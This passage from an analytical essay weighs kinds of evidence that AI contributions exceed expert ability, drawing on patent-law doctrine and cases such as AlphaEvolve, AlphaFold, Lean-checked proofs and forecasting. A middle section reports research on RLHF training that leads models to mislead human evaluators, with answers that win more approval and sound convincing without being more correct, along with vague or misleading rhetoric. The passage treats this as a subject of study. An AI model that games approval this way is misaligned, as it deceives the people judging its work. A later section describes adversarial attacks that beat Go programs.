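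The experts gave each of the 50 documents a similarity score from 1 for completely original to 5 for a direct copy of an existing method. They considered only two completely original. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 percent of the documents. The figure was 36 percent including cases where the authors could not be reached. Two of the four examples that Si's team had released were among the confirmed cases.

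The study had no comparison group of human proposals, so it doesn't show that the AI system copied more than people do. Experts told to find a source will find some resemblance in almost anything, and many human research proposals are close to earlier work. But the confirmed cases don't depend on that comparison, and they show that work can seem new until someone searches hard for precedents. Praise for novelty is therefore stronger evidence when the reviewer has searched for precedents than when the reviewer merely doesn't know of any.

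#### Training a model to win approval

Praise is also weaker evidence if developers have trained the model to earn it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the "reward model", learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program, which they could run and test. After training, people accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, depending on the task and reward model, but hardly any more of it was correct. In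 one setting, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. Because the model answering the questions could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, training could only teach it to sound convincing.

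The researchers then gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer base model with a longer memory. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. However, they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

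Wen's team replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that cutting long texts is common in training and that people short of time can't check long documents either.

The critics have the better argument about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to avoid both faults. The reply is stronger for contributions that experts cannot check, because the judges of those contributions lack the information they need. But neither team tested exactly that situation, which requires a model that can read the whole passage and a judge that cannot. In these experiments, the model and the judge were either both well informed or both badly informed.

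Other evidence also suggests that responses can win more approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports experiments in which RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On a political benchmark, it also increased vague "weasel words" by about 10 percent, and empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements by between 4 and 6 percent each.

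The weight given to experts' praise for an AI contribution should depend on whether the developer trained the model on similar experts' ratings. Such training makes a mediocre contribution more likely to win praise, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Disbelief before the result

Robbins thought it "entirely justified" to infer that an invention was not obvious if an expert had earlier said it could not work. The expert knew the field, thought about the problem and came to the wrong conclusion.

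Darrow sets conditions for treating expert doubt as evidence. The doubters should know the field well, their doubts should concern a technical difficulty, later events must prove them wrong, and nothing important should have changed in between. He discusses a patent on trading cards with a piece of memorabilia attached, such as a scrap of a player's jersey. Experts had doubted that collectors would want the cards. Collectors did want them, but the Federal Circuit still held the cards obvious. The experts had misjudged demand, and nobody had doubted that cloth could be attached to a card.

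Disbelief can have other causes. The doubter may have a rival method to defend, or the inventor may have explained the idea badly. Some people doubt everything that comes from outside their field.

#### Why it is worth more than later praise

In the Supreme Court's water-activated battery case, experts at first disbelieved the inventor, then recognized what he had done and even sought patents on improvements. Their recognition shows that the battery was good, but only their earlier disbelief shows that people who knew the field had not seen how to make it, or at least had not seen that it would work.

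Hindsight bias, the size of the company's announcement and earlier praise from other experts can all influence an expert's praise, but they can't change an opinion recorded before the result. People also praise useful things whether or not they were hard to make.

Some invented numbers show how doubt could be stronger evidence than praise. Suppose that among contributions that turn out to be right, experts would have doubted 60 percent of those beyond their ability and 15 percent of those within it. Recorded doubt then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If they would praise 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, praise has a ratio of only 1.5.

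These ratios apply only once someone has confirmed the result. Until then, expert disbelief is evidence against a contribution, because experts who say something won't work are usually right. A company therefore can't cite widespread doubt as evidence of its model's exceptional ability before the model's answer has been checked.

#### How to find a doubter for anything

Most successful proposals had at least one doubter. If fifty people comment on a proposal and each has a 5 percent chance of dismissing it for no good reason, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will. The company can then quote that person. The relevant figure is how many of the experts who gave an opinion doubted the proposal.

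Developers can also choose among proposals. Specialists might look at a hundred AI-generated designs and give each a 3 percent chance of working. If the developer tests all of them and three work, that is the number the experts predicted, even though each of the three will have "defied the experts". If thirty work, the experts badly underestimated the model. Even eight would be surprising, since the chance of eight or more is about 1 percent if the experts' figures are right and the designs succeed or fail independently.

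A developer could collect this evidence deliberately. Before announcing a result, it could ask a panel of specialists how likely the approach it used is to work, and publish all of their answers afterwards. It would also have to ask about approaches that had failed, or the specialists would guess that it was asking because the approach had worked. Answering would take each specialist perhaps an hour, much less than the month they would need to attempt the problem.

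Expert doubt would measure something slightly different from expert ability. A specialist may doubt an approach and still be able to carry it out, or be sure that a theorem is true and have no idea how to prove it. Mathematicians widely expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, so the proofs contradicted hardly anyone, but that doesn't mean they were easy to find.

### Surprise at the form of the answer

An answer can also surprise people who never doubted that one existed. The closest legal indicator is "unexpected results", which Darrow calls a slight oddity among the secondary considerations. It requires the judge to guess what a skilled person would have thought, while most of the others avoid that guess.

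Darrow warns against measuring surprise by how much a new compound improves on an old one, rather than by how much it differs from what a skilled person would have predicted. A tenfold increase in strength is a large improvement, but it is no surprise if chemists expected the change they made to have that effect.

#### AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the best-known surprising move by an AI system in Seoul in March 2016. Its opponent was Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Convention held that this would give the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the game, said he did not know whether the move was good or bad. Fan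 Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of the program, said it was not a human move, and soon called it beautiful.

DeepMind could measure unusually precisely how surprising this move was. Part of AlphaGo was trained on records of human games to predict what a person would play, and it assigned the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

That low probability alone would suggest a blunder, because nearly all very improbable moves are bad. There were 325 empty points on the board, and a good player would never consider most of them because playing there would be a mistake. This move was impressive because it turned out well. The stone proved useful as the fighting spread across the board, and AlphaGo won the game and later the match, although one win is rather weak evidence about the quality of one move among more than two hundred.

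In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move, the 78th, to which AlphaGo had also assigned a very low probability. Several of the program's next moves looked as strange as move 37 had, but these were mistakes, and Lee won. Both move 37 and these mistakes surprised the professionals that week, and they could not always tell at the time whether the program had looked further ahead than they had or gone wrong.

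#### Rating non-obviousness

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of surprise in AI research ideas. They defined an idea's non-obviousness as $1-v$, where $v$ is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. This measure is close to Darrow's comparison, because it concerns what someone could have predicted about the idea itself.

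One method gives a model only part of the information about a task, on the theory that a full description steers it toward familiar approaches. A language model scored the resulting ideas for non-obviousness. To check these scores, five PhD-level researchers rated 150 proposals from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the new method's proposals an average of 3.64 and a competing method's 2.97. Their ratings correlated at 0.56 with the language model's.

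A difference of 0.67 points is respectable, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. But five people are a very small panel. If two of them knew little about the ideas' fields, another five raters could give quite different averages. The raters also saw only short summaries of the proposals. Both methods used AI, and the study included no human ideas for comparison, so it gives no evidence about whether any of the ideas exceeded expert ability.

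Every proposal the researchers rated had already beaten the best existing method on its task. This feature of the design is worth copying because it removes the main alternative explanation for surprise, that an idea looks odd because it is bad.

Unfamiliar vocabulary could also explain an expert's surprise. One of the method's most successful programs detects anomalies in data by borrowing from the physics of superconductors, in which two mismatched kinds of particle can still form pairs. The program "pairs" two anomaly scores that often disagree. The combination works, scoring 0.679 compared with 0.491 for the best established method. But a data scientist who knows no superconductor physics would be surprised by the vocabulary alone. She might be much less surprised if the idea were described as a new way of combining two anomaly scores.

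### Inability to follow the answer

Robbins writes that if a skilled expert could not understand an innovation, it was unlikely to have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill. This is reasonable for a machine that already works, since the expert's confusion can't be due to a fault in the machine. But an expert may be baffled by a proof because the proof is wrong.

Experts' failure to understand a manuscript becomes better evidence of its depth as other explanations are ruled out. Suppose a hundred manuscripts have baffled every expert who tried to read them. Five are correct and deep, fifteen are correct but badly written, and eighty are wrong or empty. A baffling manuscript then has a 5 percent chance of being deep. If a machine check removes the eighty, the chance rises to 25 percent. If a good writer then rewrites the remaining twenty, and experts can easily follow fifteen of them,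 the five that are still hard to understand are the deep ones. Real manuscripts won't separate so neatly, but checking before rewriting is still the right order.

#### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The longest test of what it means when experts can't understand a piece of work came from the abc conjecture and involved no AI. The conjecture concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy $a+b=c$. If $r$ is the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$, then $r is usually larger than $c$, but not always. For example, $5+27=32$ involves only the primes 2, 3 and 5, so $r$ is 30, which is less than 32. According to the conjecture, for any exponent $k$ greater than 1, $c$ is larger than $r^k$ in only finitely many cases.

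In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, that he said proved the abc conjecture. He had invented much of the theory and vocabulary himself, and for years almost no one outside a small circle around him could say whether the argument worked. Because he had an excellent record, it was quite possible that the argument was sound and other mathematicians had failed to understand it.

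In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third paper, had a serious gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory and misunderstood it. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. In 2024 Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona proposed a way to complete the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected it. As of 2025 most number theorists did not accept the proof, and Mochizuki had publicly supported translating the theory into Lean.

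For the first six years, the fact that nobody could follow the proof was equally consistent with a masterpiece and a mistake. Then two readers identified exactly where they stopped following it and why. A specific objection is much better evidence than general confusion because other experts can examine it and the author can try to answer it. If the answer fails to persuade people who have no stake in the dispute, that counts against the proof.

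The journal's acceptance of the proof, a kind of professional approval, changed few minds. The mathematicians who said they understood the proof had mostly learned it from Mochizuki or his close colleagues. Their understanding would have been stronger evidence if they could have taught it to skeptical outsiders.

#### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

An AI proof from November 2026 was better received. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that quantum computers need structured problems to achieve their largest speedups. Under their conjecture, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions could not get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research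 system running a non-public Anthropic model, and that the system found a proof on the third day.

The proof came with a Lean certificate, and later that month Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. So within weeks, no one could still say that this contribution was beyond experts' ability to judge.

The experts' understanding of the proof is weak evidence of whether they could have found it themselves. The 17 years the conjecture stayed open are better evidence, if specialists worked on it seriously. The experts can now identify which step was new to them, but only because they understand the proof.

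The certificate probably also made the proof easier to read. A reader who gets stuck in a machine-checked proof knows that the step is valid and that more effort will be rewarded, as long as the written argument matches the one the machine checked. Each time Mochizuki's readers got stuck, they had to consider that there might be nothing there to understand.

The Riemann proof lies between these cases. Lean has ruled out an error, but the proof's length alone could explain why mathematicians can't yet follow it. They can say more about its depth once someone produces a version short enough to read.

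For shorter proofs, a researcher could test whether specialists' confusion is evidence that an argument is deep. The researcher would give half of a group of specialists the correct proof and the other half a copy with an essential step broken, without telling them which they have. If the readers of the broken copy are just as confused as the others, and none of them can find the break, then the specialists' confusion is no evidence of depth.

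## Adoption, sales and copying

Adoption is fairly good evidence that a design, drug or program is useful, because a company that builds it into a product loses money if it doesn't work, whereas an expert can praise it without risking anything. Patent lawyers have argued for sixty years about whether adoption is also evidence that an invention was hard to make. Those who think it is reason that someone would have made an obvious and lucrative invention earlier.

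### Kitch's chain

In a 1966 article on *Graham v. John Deere*, the law professor Edmund Kitch broke this argument into four inferences, which Blair-Stanek (2008) quotes in *Profits as Commercial Success*:

1. The product succeeded because of the invention.
2. People in the industry could see beforehand that such a product would succeed.
3. Because they saw this, others tried to make it.
4. They failed, since the patent's owner got there first.

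The argument holds only if all four inferences do, though each may be reasonable on its own. If each is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is $0.7^4$, or about 24 percent. The nexus requirement helps only with the link between the invention and the sales, and even perfect proof of that link would raise the chance to only 34 percent. For an 80 percent chance that all four hold, each would have to be about 95 percent likely.

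The 24 percent is the chance that the sales reflect other people's failure to make the invention. It is not the chance that the invention was difficult, because a difficult invention can sell well even if nobody else tried to make it. Direct records of people who tried and failed make the chain of inferences unnecessary.

Kitch also pointed out that patents on unsuccessful products seldom reach a court. Most patent owners in a lawsuit can therefore point to some success, whether or not their invention was obvious. AI companies similarly announce the results they deployed and not the ones their engineers abandoned.

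### Merges's criticism and the replies

In 1988, Merges complained that the Federal Circuit had turned commercial success from a tiebreaker into "a virtual trump card". He used economic research on innovation to attack all four inferences. A product may sell because its maker has better distribution or more capital. Firms have incomplete information, so many may not see that a product would succeed. A firm that does see it may still not try to develop the product, because a better product would compete with its own. University researchers often follow academic priorities instead of the market. The first company to sell a working product isn't always the first to have had the idea, so others may not have failed. Merges would give much more weight to direct evidence that others had failed.

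Merck had patented a once-a-week dose of an osteoporosis drug. Three judges gave its sales little weight because an earlier patent had legally barred competitors from selling their own versions. The full Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc* (2005), and Judge Alan Lourie dissented. "Success is success," he wrote, and once a court has found it, the only other question is whether the invention caused it. He considered the failure of others a separate matter.

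The three judges had the better argument about difficulty. If the law kept competitors out, their absence isn't evidence of what they could have invented. Lourie's view makes more sense if success deserves protection for its own sake. Kitch himself defended commercial success on such grounds in 1977, arguing that businesses sign valuable contracts relying on a successful patent. That may be a good reason to uphold the patent, but it doesn't show that the invention was difficult.

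Blair-Stanek accepts the basic inference but objects that courts usually measure success by revenue, although companies compete for profit. He imagines a firm that sells three million mousetraps a year for $1 each and makes 10 cents on each. It then invents a better trap, which also costs 90 cents to make, and sells a million a year for $2 each. Revenue falls from $3 million to $2 million, but profit rises from $300,000 to $1.1 million. A court that looked only at revenue would miss the success. A product can also have large sales because its maker sells it at a loss, and then the low price may explain the sales better than the invention does.

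Revenue also means little unless the size of the market is known. Darrow discusses a water treatment system that earned $13 million over seven years, which the Federal Circuit accepted as commercial success. He points out that $13 million would be impressive in a $14 million market but not in a $1.4 billion one.

### Copying and licensing

Competitors usually know a field better than customers do, so their behavior may be better evidence. A rival that could easily design something just as good has little reason to copy an invention or pay for it. Darrow reports that copying is most persuasive when it is exact and many alternatives exist, because the copier passed over all of them.

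Competitors may also copy an invention for reasons unrelated to its merits. Changing an approved drug makes it much more expensive for a drug company to get its own version approved, so the company copies the drug exactly, however easy it was to invent. Copying software may take so little work that people copy even a trivial program rather than write their own.

Licensing has the same problem, because a license may cost less than a lawsuit or come in a package with other patents, as did the Westinghouse license that Hand dismissed. Darrow adds that some companies take a license just to stay on good terms with the rest of their industry. A license is better evidence if it costs far more than a lawsuit. Even then, it shows mainly that the buyer expected a court to uphold the patent, so it is somewhat circular for a court to rely on it.

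### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini language models to write and revise programs. A separate program scores each version, and the models keep revising the better ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, had been in use for over a year. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

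This rule does well on parts of Kitch's chain where many products do badly. Advertising and price had nothing to do with its success. Google already knew that idle machines cost money, and it had a strong reason to look for such savings. On computers that cost $10 billion a year, for example, 0.7 percent is worth $70 million, enough to pay a hundred engineers $700,000 each. But the announcement doesn't include how much work engineers had already put into finding a better rule. Nobody outside Google could have tried to improve its scheduler, so outsiders were in much the same position as Merck's competitors.

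Some of AlphaEvolve's other successes are weaker evidence of difficulty. It changed low-level instructions for graphics chips, which sped up a routine used in many AI models by up to 32.5 percent. Google DeepMind notes that engineers don't usually change these instructions, because compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) already optimize them heavily. If few experts had tried, the speedup is weak evidence that they couldn't have succeeded.

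Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of quickly accessible data, while earlier work had taken people months. This is a claim about speed, and it implies that experts could do comparable work in months.

The same update quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips. He may have meant a change announced in 2025, in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already highly optimized. In their technical paper on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary chip-design software independently found the same saving at a later stage. If Dean meant this circuit, existing tools could find the improvement even though it was counterintuitive to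 people.

Outside customers give better evidence than Google does. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4 percent more efficient than its previous, heavily optimized ones. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private trial for customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. But Google chose which customers' results to publish and did not say how many customers tried AlphaEvolve and gained nothing. It did give a success rate for mathematics, reporting that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to about 20 percent of more than 50 open problems.

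#### Who or what deserves the credit

Even if a result is excellent, the AI system may not be the main reason. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, a way of scoring the results, and instructions based on expert advice. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists spent many months learning how to guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

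People may also step in when a system gets stuck. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest to write fast code for graphics chips. The agents searched for better code, but people set the goal and the tests, collected reference code, and switched between GPT and Claude models when progress stalled. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes continuing a search with either specific hints about algorithms or a generic prompt. The search made no further progress with the generic prompt.

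Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much expert hints affect the results of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve matched its earlier published result in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, and in one of three when the hints were minimal. Three runs per setting are too few to say much.

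Their evidence from another problem is stronger. AlphaEvolve and all the systems they tested had lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the systems could search a larger class of functions, and all three systems they ran reached 0.3482 on a budget of $20 each. This made the total improvement roughly twenty times as large, and most of it came from the human reformulation.

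Gideoni and colleagues also tried much simpler searches. In one, they asked Gemini for a batch of programs, showed it a random selection of those that ran, and asked for more. This matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of nine problems, probably at a much lower cost. It did far worse at fitting spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where it fitted 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve fitted 593. AlphaEvolve's elaborate search may therefore add little on some problems and a great deal on others, although its larger budget could also explain the gap on the sphere problem.

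For a claim that AI exceeds expert ability, it matters less whether the credit belongs to the language model or to the search around it than whether it belongs to the people who set up the problem. AI developers can investigate this more easily than patent owners can, because they can run the system again with something changed:

| Possible cause of success | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|
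| Human guidance | Give the system the problem without hints or an expert's formulation |
| Computing power | Give a simpler method the same budget |
| Data | Let competitors use the same data |
| The developer's market position | See whether customers choose the product without knowing who made it |

Other developers soon copied AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions three open-source systems that followed it: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But the copying is no evidence about the AI's own ability, because these developers copied a system that Google's researchers had designed rather than something the system had discovered. Copying shows that competitors believe in a design, but they can be wrong, and the results of the simple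 searches suggest that the copies contain parts they don't always need.

### Google's chip layouts

A company's own use of a method may not settle a dispute about it. To lay out a chip, engineers decide where to put large components, such as blocks of memory, so that the wires stay short and the chip runs fast without using too much power. In *Nature* in June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that an AI system could do this in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human experts. They said Google had used it to design its next AI chip.

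Other researchers disputed the comparison. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on other chips and had used too little computing power. After investigating, *Nature* let the paper stand and published an addendum in September 2024. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Google had its reputation to defend and Igor Markov, one of the main critics, worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software.

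Google's supporters pointed to its use of the method. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the system had laid out parts of three generations of Google's chips, from 10 blocks in the first to 25 in the third. This is good evidence that the layouts worked, since a company is unlikely to risk an expensive chip on a bad one. It doesn't show that they were better than the best alternative, because Google had invented the method it chose, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without its secret chip designs. According to Google, the chipmaker MediaTek has adapted the method for its own chips. MediaTek's choice is somewhat better evidence of an advantage over the alternatives, since MediaTek had not invented the method and could buy other software.

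The chips' later success will not settle the question either. Google DeepMind reports that by May 2026 AlphaEvolve had also become a regular tool in designing them, which makes it even harder to tell how much the layout contributes to a chip's success.

### AlphaFold

Unlike Google's scheduling rule, AlphaFold has mostly outside users. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In July 2021 Google DeepMind and a European research institute opened a free database of its predictions, which held more than 200 million a year later. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. By November 2025 the company reported over three million users.

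The database had no success by Blair-Stanek's measure, because its owners gave it away. Being free also explains some of its popularity. Working out a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, so a biologist would probably look up a free prediction even if it were only moderately reliable.

Adoption is better evidence when the users would notice a mistake. Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the pattern that X-rays make when they pass through a crystal of it, and they often need an approximate model of the shape to interpret the pattern. A badly wrong prediction from AlphaFold will not fit their data. Unlike the number of visitors to AlphaFold's database, crystallographers' success with its predictions is evidence that many of the predictions are right.

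AlphaFold was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades. It could not have succeeded without them, but its competitors had the same public data, so the data don't explain why it did better. Google's computing power may explain some of the difference, but the ideas of Google DeepMind's researchers evidently mattered a great deal. After hearing them outline their approach, David Baker's university laboratory built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy with much less computing power.

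Several groups also copied AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in May 2024 without its code and with limits on its online use. These groups needed a version they could run freely, so they would have had reason to copy it even if an equally good design had been easy to find.

The long history of failed attempts to predict protein shapes, together with AlphaFold's accuracy in blind tests, is much better evidence that its predictions were beyond experts than its popularity is. Experimenters can still find many of these shapes if they have enough time, so the claim holds only for experts who have to predict a shape from the protein's sequence alone.

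### Adoption comes late

The first user of a contribution can't rely on anyone else's experience. A hospital might prefer to wait until others have tried a new AI-designed treatment, but if every hospital waits, there will never be any experience to learn from. If ten more hospitals then adopt the treatment only because the first one did, their decisions add hardly any evidence to the first hospital's, at least until they report how their patients fared.

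The first adopter of an AI contribution has to rely on evidence other than adoption. Before Google put AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuit into a chip, the design had to pass tests confirming that it still did the same calculations. For anyone who knows the test results, Google's decision to use the circuit adds very little evidence that it was correct.

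## Results that can be scored without understanding the work

Some results can be scored without understanding how an AI system reached them. A hospital can test a system on old cases whose outcome it already knows and check whether the system named the right disease. Similarly, a game of Go has a winner, and the proof checker Lean either accepts or rejects a proof.

How much a score can prove depends on where the right answer comes from. Rules determine who won a game and events determine which forecast was right, so a machine can in principle outperform every human. In medicine, the right answer usually comes from doctors, so a system that always agrees with them has only matched what some experts had already done, though it may have needed less time or information.

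### Unexpected results in patent law

In patent law, a judge can also assess "unexpected results" without knowing much chemistry, by comparing a compound's measured properties with chemists' predictions. Ni cites Thomas's finding that such results featured in most of the cases soon after *KSR* in which secondary considerations helped save a patent.

The owner has to compare the invention with the closest thing already known. Courts give more weight to a new property than to an expected property that is unexpectedly strong. In a 1978 case that Ni cites, a drug's unexpected lack of addictiveness helped the inventor, even though chemists could have predicted how well the drug worked.

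In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Lemley objects that this doctrine conflicts with another, under which an invention is obvious if people in the field had reason to try it and would have expected to succeed. In 2007 the Federal Circuit considered Pfizer's patent on a salt of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine. Pfizer had chosen the salt because an earlier form of the drug stuck to tablet-making machinery. Chemists routinely tried different salts to solve such problems, so the court held the invention obvious, however good this salt's properties were. Lemley thinks unexpected results should never overcome obviousness in such cases, because a surprising outcome shows no special insight if ordinary scientists would have run the experiment anyway.

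Lemley has a better argument about insight than Conley (2011), whose *Balancing "Obvious to Try" with Unexpected Results* holds that an invention with a truly unexpected result could not have been obvious. Chemists can know that an experiment is worth running without knowing everything it will show. Ni describes a 2023 decision, *Vanda v. Teva*, in which the Federal Circuit also let a reasonable expectation of success outweigh an unexpected result.

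His objection applies more strongly to AI systems that run or simulate experiments in bulk, because a large enough batch will contain a few surprises by chance. Predicting the surprising compounds beforehand would show real ability, whereas reporting them afterwards may show only that the system ran many experiments.

### Proofs that a program accepts

Machine-checked proof is the purest case of scoring without understanding. Lean treats a theorem as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object that fits the description. Checking a proof takes several steps:

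1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from the Mathlib library or new ones.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof, usually as a series of commands such as "use induction" or "split this into cases".
3. Lean expands the commands into one long argument that leaves nothing out.
4. A small program, the kernel, checks every step of this argument against a fixed set of logical rules. If a command has a bug and produces a bad argument, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the commands or the model that chose them.
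5. Someone asks Lean to list the assumptions the proof depends on. The list should normally contain nothing beyond three standard axioms. Lean lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry", and any gap shows up on this list, as does an extra axiom that a model has slipped in.

The kernel could itself contain a bug, which is why people also ran independently written checkers on the Riemann proof.

Lean can't check whether the theorem in step 1 is the one that mathematicians meant. Its conventions sometimes differ from ordinary ones, so that 3 − 5 equals 0 when the numbers are whole numbers starting from zero. A small omission can also change a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive numbers, and leaving out the word "positive" would make it false, because $0^3+1^3=1^3$. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion.

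In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124 within hours. The proof was correct, but it settled an easy version of the problem. Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and had left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem followed from a known result, though nobody had noticed.

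Matching the statement to the intended theorem is usually far less work than reading the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The Lean statement excludes $s=1$ because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean assigns it a value anyway. A number theorist can check this statement and the definition of $\zeta$ it uses without reading the 17 million lines of proof. Theorems about fluids or newly invented objects need longer definitions, which leave more room for mistakes, such as the mismatch that Bastounis and his coauthors found in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work.

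Machine checking doesn't measure difficulty. The kernel accepts any correct and complete proof, whether of a student's exercise or of the Riemann hypothesis. But a company that fixes a list of thousands of problems in advance, as OpenAI did for its October manuscripts, can use machine checking to count how many its model proved, without asking mathematicians to read every attempt.

### Go programs and the amateur who beat one

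Games have the longest record of such results. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, an improved version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals in the winter of 2016–17 and won them all. By 2022 anyone could download KataGo, a free program stronger than any human player.

That November, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a way to beat KataGo. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, with the sole aim of defeating it. The second program eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it was a weak Go player that human amateurs could easily beat. It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and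 won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 the group tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91 percent of their games against the first defence, 81 percent against the second and 78 percent against the third. Most of these attackers had found variants of the same trap.

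The original scores were accurate. These programs are superhuman against people who play normal Go, and no professional seems to have found the trap in ordinary play. But being stronger than any human in a normal game doesn't mean that no human can win. The professionals who lost those 60 games had no chance to study the program for weeks and search for its weaknesses. If they'd had a copy and a research team, measured human ability would have been higher.

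### Forecasts that come true

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the model replies, so the model can't have read it in its training data. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is $(p-o)^2$ for each question, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

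The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing forecasting test called ForecastBench, in which lower scores are better. In October 2025 it reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the institute adjusted the scores for differences in difficulty. It projected from the trend that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have become much stronger since GPT-4.5, so the gap may well have closed.

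A single forecast that comes true is worth very little. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance, another gives it 60 percent, and it happens. The likelihood ratio in favor of the first is 80/60, or about 1.3. After twenty independent questions like this, of which sixteen turn out yes and four no, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{16}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{4}\approx 6$$

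This is modest evidence, even though the first forecaster's probabilities were exactly right. Correctly predicting one famous election is almost no evidence of a model's forecasting ability, especially if its developer chose which prediction to advertise.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

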